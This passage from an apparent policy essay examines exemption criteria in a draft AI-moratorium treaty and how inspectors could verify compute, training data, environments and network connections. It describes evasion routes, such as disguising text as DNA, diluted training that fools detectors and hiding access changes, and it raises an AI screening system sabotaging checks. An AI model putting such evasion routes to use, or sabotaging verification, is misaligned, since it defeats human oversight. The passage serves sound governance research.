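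The action criterion is much less appealing when the list applies to the network. Its supporters wanted to exempt capable models that people had safely confined, but the repaired clause does not exempt them. For example, a driverless car built on a language model would not qualify, because the underlying model can write. The clause's last sentence also creates a problem, because the network still exists after its exemption ends. The treaty would then have to control how the network is used, which a halt to training was meant to avoid.

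Developers should not make the final decision about whether a system meets any of these conditions. Under the amended AI Act, whether a component has a safety function depends on its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider". This is reasonable in a law about products, because a company that misdescribes its product risks fines and lawsuits later. But under a moratorium, a developer could obtain a forbidden model by describing it falsely.

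### Where language begins and ends

Defining "natural language" would also require drafters to rule on borderline material, though the term looks much easier to define than the permitted actions. A novel clearly counts and a radar recording doesn't, but a good deal of material falls between the two.

Even if the language criterion covers code, drafters still have to decide whether it covers chess notation, spreadsheet formulas and raw processor instructions. Programs also contain ordinary English, such as a variable named "overdue_rent" or a comment about why tenants pay late. A developer could delete the comments and rename the variables, but a model trained on the remaining code would still learn programming.

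Developers of a tumour detector may label each scan "malignant" or "benign", or they may attach the radiologist's full report. A limit on the share of words in the data would not safely separate labels from reports, because a small share of a large dataset can still be a lot of text. In a training run of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 10 billion tokens, which is about 7.5 billion words or 75,000 long books. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on only about 7,000 books. A fixed vocabulary of labels would be safer, but it would exclude the reports, which may contain the most useful medical information. Images can also contain writing. A million screenshots of web pages are images by file format, but a model can learn to read them.

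Chemists write molecules as strings of letters, musicians write scores, and the XLand agents received their goals as logical formulas. None of these is natural language. Esperanto is an invented language, so strictly speaking it isn't natural language either. A developer could therefore translate all its training text into Esperanto and claim an exemption meant for systems that don't use natural language.

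MIRI's idea for safer medical research uses a special-purpose language, which raises the same difficulty because the language could just as easily describe what landlords want from their tenants. The important thing is what the symbols describe, so a drafter might exclude any data that records what people think, want or do. This would also exclude shopping records and perhaps chess games between people.

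A transcription model learns from language and produces it, so it wouldn't qualify for an exemption limited to systems that don't use language, even if it can do nothing but transcribe. A model that identifies birds from forest recordings is also a borderline case, because the recordings may include hikers talking. The EU's new codes for testing organisations don't settle such cases. A transcription model seems to fit both the code for signals and audio and the code for text. An organisation that wants to test it can apply for both, so the overlap adds some paperwork. In a moratorium, the choice between the two codes could decide whether the training was legal.

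Officials could still settle most of these questions before training begins, because the data already exist. They could publish rulings that code and Esperanto count as language, that labels from a fixed vocabulary don't, and that background speech is acceptable if the developer filters out what it can. Some rulings would be crude, and a few harmless models would lose their exemption. But connecting a model to a new machine doesn't change the data it was trained on, so a ruling would hold until somebody retrained the model. Under the action clause, officials would have to rule again on each new machine, reagent and phrase.

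The language criterion is therefore easier to write into a treaty, but that doesn't make it a better guide to danger. Even with perfect definitions, it would exempt the chemical plant's controller, which the action clause doesn't exempt because a gas leak wouldn't stay inside the plant.

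## Whether inspectors could check the limits

Even a well-worded exemption is of little use if developers can ignore its limits undetected. The United States and China would each want evidence that the other's developers were keeping to the limits. How much evidence they need depends on the criterion for exemption.

Under the compute criterion, inspectors have to know how many chips a developer has, how fast they run and for how long. Under the language criterion, they also have to see the training data and confirm that the developer didn't start from an existing language model. The action criterion requires the most checking, because inspectors have to examine the environment the system was trained in, the outputs it can produce and everything people later connect it to.

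### The checks in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues built the checks in MIRI's draft treaty around computation. There are four main steps:

1. Within 120 days, each country finds every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and brings it under monitoring at a declared site. It gives the technical body a register of the chips, with locations and serial numbers, and updates it at least every 90 days.
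2. Outside these sites, nobody may link up more than 16 H100-equivalents. Countries give 14 days' notice before they move AI chips, and even a broken chip counts as a working one until officials have certified its destruction.
3. At the declared sites, inspectors work out whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. They can use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, or have the operator declare the work and then run some of it again. If they still can't tell, the operator must switch the chips off.
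4. Before American and Chinese inspectors approve a training run above 10²² FLOP, they check at the site that the developer's code uses only techniques on the approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model behaves worryingly.

Smaller clusters of chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult. A country that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, and the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the American and Chinese governments must both approve each inspection, so either could block a visit to its own secret data centre. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that the Chemical Weapons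 Convention gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no country has yet requested one.

The checks provide much more information about computation than about actions:

| Check | What inspectors learn about computation | What they learn about actions |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | The most that a site could compute | Nothing |
| Power, heat and network measurements | Roughly how hard the chips are working, and perhaps whether they are training | At most, that data are leaving the site |
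| Training code and data | Whether the developer's FLOP estimate is plausible | What the system practises and which outputs it can produce |
| Running declared work again | Whether the declaration is accurate | Whether the developer used the declared environment |

An agent's practice environment is a program, so a developer who hands over all the training code has to include it. But the approved list covers training techniques, and a developer can use the same technique to train a Go program or an agent in a simulated office. The draft doesn't limit the inspectors' reasons for refusing approval, so they could refuse to approve the office agent, but the draft has no standard for judging an action space.

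### How ready the tools are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large AI projects. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that tap the network cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. Governments could start whistleblower programmes and interviews quickly, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. Baker and colleagues think a determined country could probably get around the technical methods until engineers substantially improve them.

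Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that secure chip features would take two to five years to develop, and in November 2025 they knew of no significant progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also examines how governments could check compliance with several possible agreements. IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed to the report, says its assumptions about both technology and politics are deliberately pessimistic.

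Researchers have since made some progress in telling training from other work. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. Software learned the pattern of current the chip draws when idle or running a finished model, and flagged anything different. It detected all 188 stretches of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

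Kimpson's software needs no examples of cheating, which is an advantage over earlier detectors. Kimpson reports that Rahman and Tajdari's detector recognised training with 98% accuracy, but caught only 43% of it when the operator used a diluted form of a lightweight training method. Kimpson didn't test the software against diluted training or an operator who adapts to the detector, and the tests used a tiny model with 168 million parameters.

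The method also depends on recordings that contain only the permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the software completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and regularly test the alarm with hidden training of their own.

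An alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. In Kimpson's tests, training and ordinary non-AI computing set off the alarm about equally strongly. The current is therefore very unlikely to show whether a system is being trained to play Go or to run an office.

Scher and colleagues also suggest limiting the speed of the connections between chips, because chips that train a model usually exchange far more data than chips that run one. This would work less well for systems that learn by playing, because they may spend most of their computation on practice games, and the record of a Go game takes up only a few hundred bytes. The chips running the games could be far from the chips training the network, as long as they regularly received the updated network.

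### Checking the training data

Under the language criterion, a developer has to prove which data a network was trained on. In an early proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), developers would keep a transcript of every large training run, containing the settings, the data in the order it was used and snapshots of the network taken during training. An inspector could then pick two consecutive snapshots, repeat the training between them and check whether the result matches the later one.

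A dishonest developer might forge a transcript that leads to the same network. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the term "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince an inspector which data produced a network. They tested two defences against forgery:

- The developer commits in advance to a random seed, a number that determines the network's starting values and the order of the data. The developer then can't choose either to suit a forgery.
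- Inspectors test each snapshot on the data it should have seen most recently, because a network is briefly much better at predicting data it has just trained on.

Their procedures caught all the attacks known from earlier research. The random seed is especially useful for the language criterion because a network that starts from random numbers can't have started as a language model. Inspectors could use the seed to check whether a developer trained a driving network from scratch or built it from a chatbot.

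Replaying the training used to be inexact because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Inspectors had to tolerate small differences, and a developer could hide something in them. Researchers can now replay some smaller runs exactly. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes an exact replay of all 300 steps of a run that adapted a 14-billion-parameter model. With *OPEN-1B* (2026), the company Gensyn released a language model whose training anyone can check by reproducing any single step exactly on one ordinary machine, even though the original run was spread over many. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses cryptographic proofs to let a developer show that it trained on a particular dataset without revealing all of the data.

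But a replay only shows which data a developer used, and that data could be disguised. Three DNA letters have 4³ = 64 combinations, enough for the alphabet, digits and punctuation, so a developer could rewrite a whole library as DNA and call the result a genome model. Baker and colleagues suggest several checks for disguised data. Inspectors could look for statistical signs of English, since a simple code preserves how often each letter occurs. They could also ask which public database a sequence came from, or test how well an existing genome model predicts it.

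Tracing every sequence would take too long, so inspectors would have to sample. If a share p of the records is false and they check k records at random, then

Probability of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to records of network traffic. They calculate that if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching the falsification. If 0.01% are false, inspectors would need about 32,000 checks for the same chance. In a 10-trillion-token training run, 0.01% is a billion tokens, or about 7,500 books. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could eventually verify a rule about 90% of a large model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it.

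Systems that learn by playing are harder to check. A Go program trains on games it plays against itself, which don't exist until training is under way. The developer can't put them in a random order beforehand, so part of the first defence doesn't work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer could hand over the program that generated any artificial data. For a Go program, this includes the environment, so inspectors would have to examine some environments even if the treaty used only the language criterion.

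### Checking the environment

Inspectors would have to read an environment's code. In a Go simulator, they should find a board, the rules and a function that accepts one of 362 moves. In a simulated office, they would find commands for sending messages, editing files and paying invoices. The code would also show whether the developer keeps changing the agent's goals, and whether its controls would work outside the simulation.

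Large environments are much harder to check. A developer may use a language model to write new worlds during training, so the code an inspector has read may not describe what the agent is doing a few days later. Scher proposes that an AI system screen all the code at high-risk companies and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that the AI system was given all the code, that nobody had tricked it and that it wasn't sabotaging the checks. Sabotage is a particular concern because the treaty is meant to prevent loss of control over AI.

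### Checking the connections

The simplest safeguard during training is to cut the site off from outside networks, so the system can't email anyone even if its code contains a command to do so. Inspectors can look for cables and antennas and leave cameras behind.

Many data centres need some outside connection, however, and Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device to monitor it. The device would cover every link between the site and the outside world and compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the data changes. The inspectors would keep only the hashes. They could later select some of them and require the operator to send the original data to a separate secure facility, where computers would check the data without showing them to the inspectors. This check would reveal whether a system had been ordering chemicals during its training.

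The design develops an idea from Harack and colleagues, who call such a monitored boundary a "digital perimeter". Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design also requires physical monitoring of the site, so that no traffic can leave by another route. Some of the most dangerous connections could be at sensitive sites such as military data centres, but the draft treaty might make monitoring difficult there because it lets these sites restrict foreign inspectors' access.

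None of these checks tracks the network after it leaves the site. Baker and colleagues concentrate on projects that use thousands of chips for months, and warn that smaller ones could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error. Whistleblowers are also less help, because a single engineer can connect a finished model to a payment system. By contrast, OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, any of whom might have reported a violation. Baker and colleagues think secure chips and network taps might keep a model contained, for example by encrypting it so that only approved chips can run it. But governments might have to replace many existing chips first.

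Alternatively, a treaty could require developers to declare every tool and account that a system can use, and inspectors could compare the list with what they find. Developers seem to publish nothing this complete today. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first public database of AI agents in use, found that developers generally gave plenty of information about what their agents could do but little about safety and risk management.

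The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 widely used agents under six headings, including autonomy and control. It notes that even basic questions, such as where people deploy agents, still have no clear answer. A database of popular products would also miss tools that a hospital adds to its own copy of a model, and probably any model that a company keeps for internal use.

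### How inspectors told bombers apart

Arms-control negotiators had a similar problem with aircraft. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, limited heavy bombers. But an air force can use the same type of aircraft as a bomber or as a tanker that refuels other planes, and the two may look almost identical in a satellite photograph.

The treaty text in *1979 SALT II* (1979) first lists the heavy bomber types: the American B-52 and B-1, the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev, and any future type that could do the same job at least as well. The Fourth Agreed Statement, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT II*, excluded any aircraft of these types that had "functionally related observable differences" indicating that it could not carry out a heavy bomber's mission.

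Under SALT II, the difference between a tanker and a bomber had to be visible to the other side and affect what the aircraft could do. Removing a tanker's bomb bay would meet both requirements. Painting it white would make it easy to recognise but wouldn't stop it from carrying bombs. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified the treaty, but both kept to its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

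START I, signed in 1991, again limited heavy bombers and also limited their weapons, according to the treaty text published by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor. Scher and colleagues write that the treaty led to hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. An inspector standing next to an aircraft can check details that a satellite would miss.

Inspectors with access to a network that can only choose Go moves can count its outputs, and the limit on those outputs restricts what the network can do. If a general model is instead placed behind software that blocks everything except Go moves, the model itself keeps its other abilities, much as an ordinary bomber can still carry bombs when its crew has orders not to load any.

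An AI system's connections are much easier to change than an aircraft's fittings. Mechanics need a hangar, spare parts and time to turn a tanker back into a bomber, and they have to repeat the work on every aircraft. An administrator can give an AI system access to a bank account in seconds, apply the same setting to 10,000 copies and reverse it well within the 24 hours before a challenge inspection. The change is also easier to hide, because a server with access to the bank looks like one without it. If the traffic is encrypted, someone watching the cable may be unable to tell a payment from a software update.

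### A declared Go run

Suppose a company declares that it will train a Go program through self-play, using 5 × 10²³ FLOP on 1,000 H100 chips at a monitored site. The chips would need about 12 days at half their maximum 16-bit speed. Inspectors might first ask why anyone would use so much computation on Go. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar sanity check for a company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computation on weather simulations.

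If the company has a good answer, the inspectors could try to confirm its other claims:

| The company's claim | What inspectors could confirm | What would rest on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The run used 5 × 10²³ FLOP | The number of chips and the length of the run | The exact amount of computation |
| The network started from random numbers | The seed, if the company committed to it beforehand | Very little |
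| The network practised only Go | The simulator's code, the 362 outputs and a replay of random parts of the run | That exact replay works for large self-play runs |
| The system contacted nothing outside | The cables and, with a device like the one Cankaya and colleagues designed, the traffic | That there is no hidden link |
| The chips did no other work | Most of it, by comparing the current with supervised recordings | A small share of the computation |
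| People will use the network only for Go | Nothing during training | Everything |

The number of chips gives only a loose limit on the computation. At full speed in an 8-bit format, the chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, four times the declared amount and twice the draft's cap. Baker and colleagues say chips' actual use ranges from below 1% to around 90% of their maximum, so inspectors would also need to take measurements or replay parts of the run. Replaying a random 1% of the run would take 16 H100s about a week.

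Inspectors could miss a secret training run even if they accounted for 95% of the declared computation. The other 5% would be 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, enough for a run that would itself need approval.

The last claim in the table hardly matters for a Go program, because a random start, a successful replay and 362 outputs would together be strong evidence that the network can only play Go, whatever people connect it to. If the company had declared an agent for a simulated office, the same checks could confirm just as much about its training, but the inspectors could not know whether somebody would connect the agent to a real office a month later.
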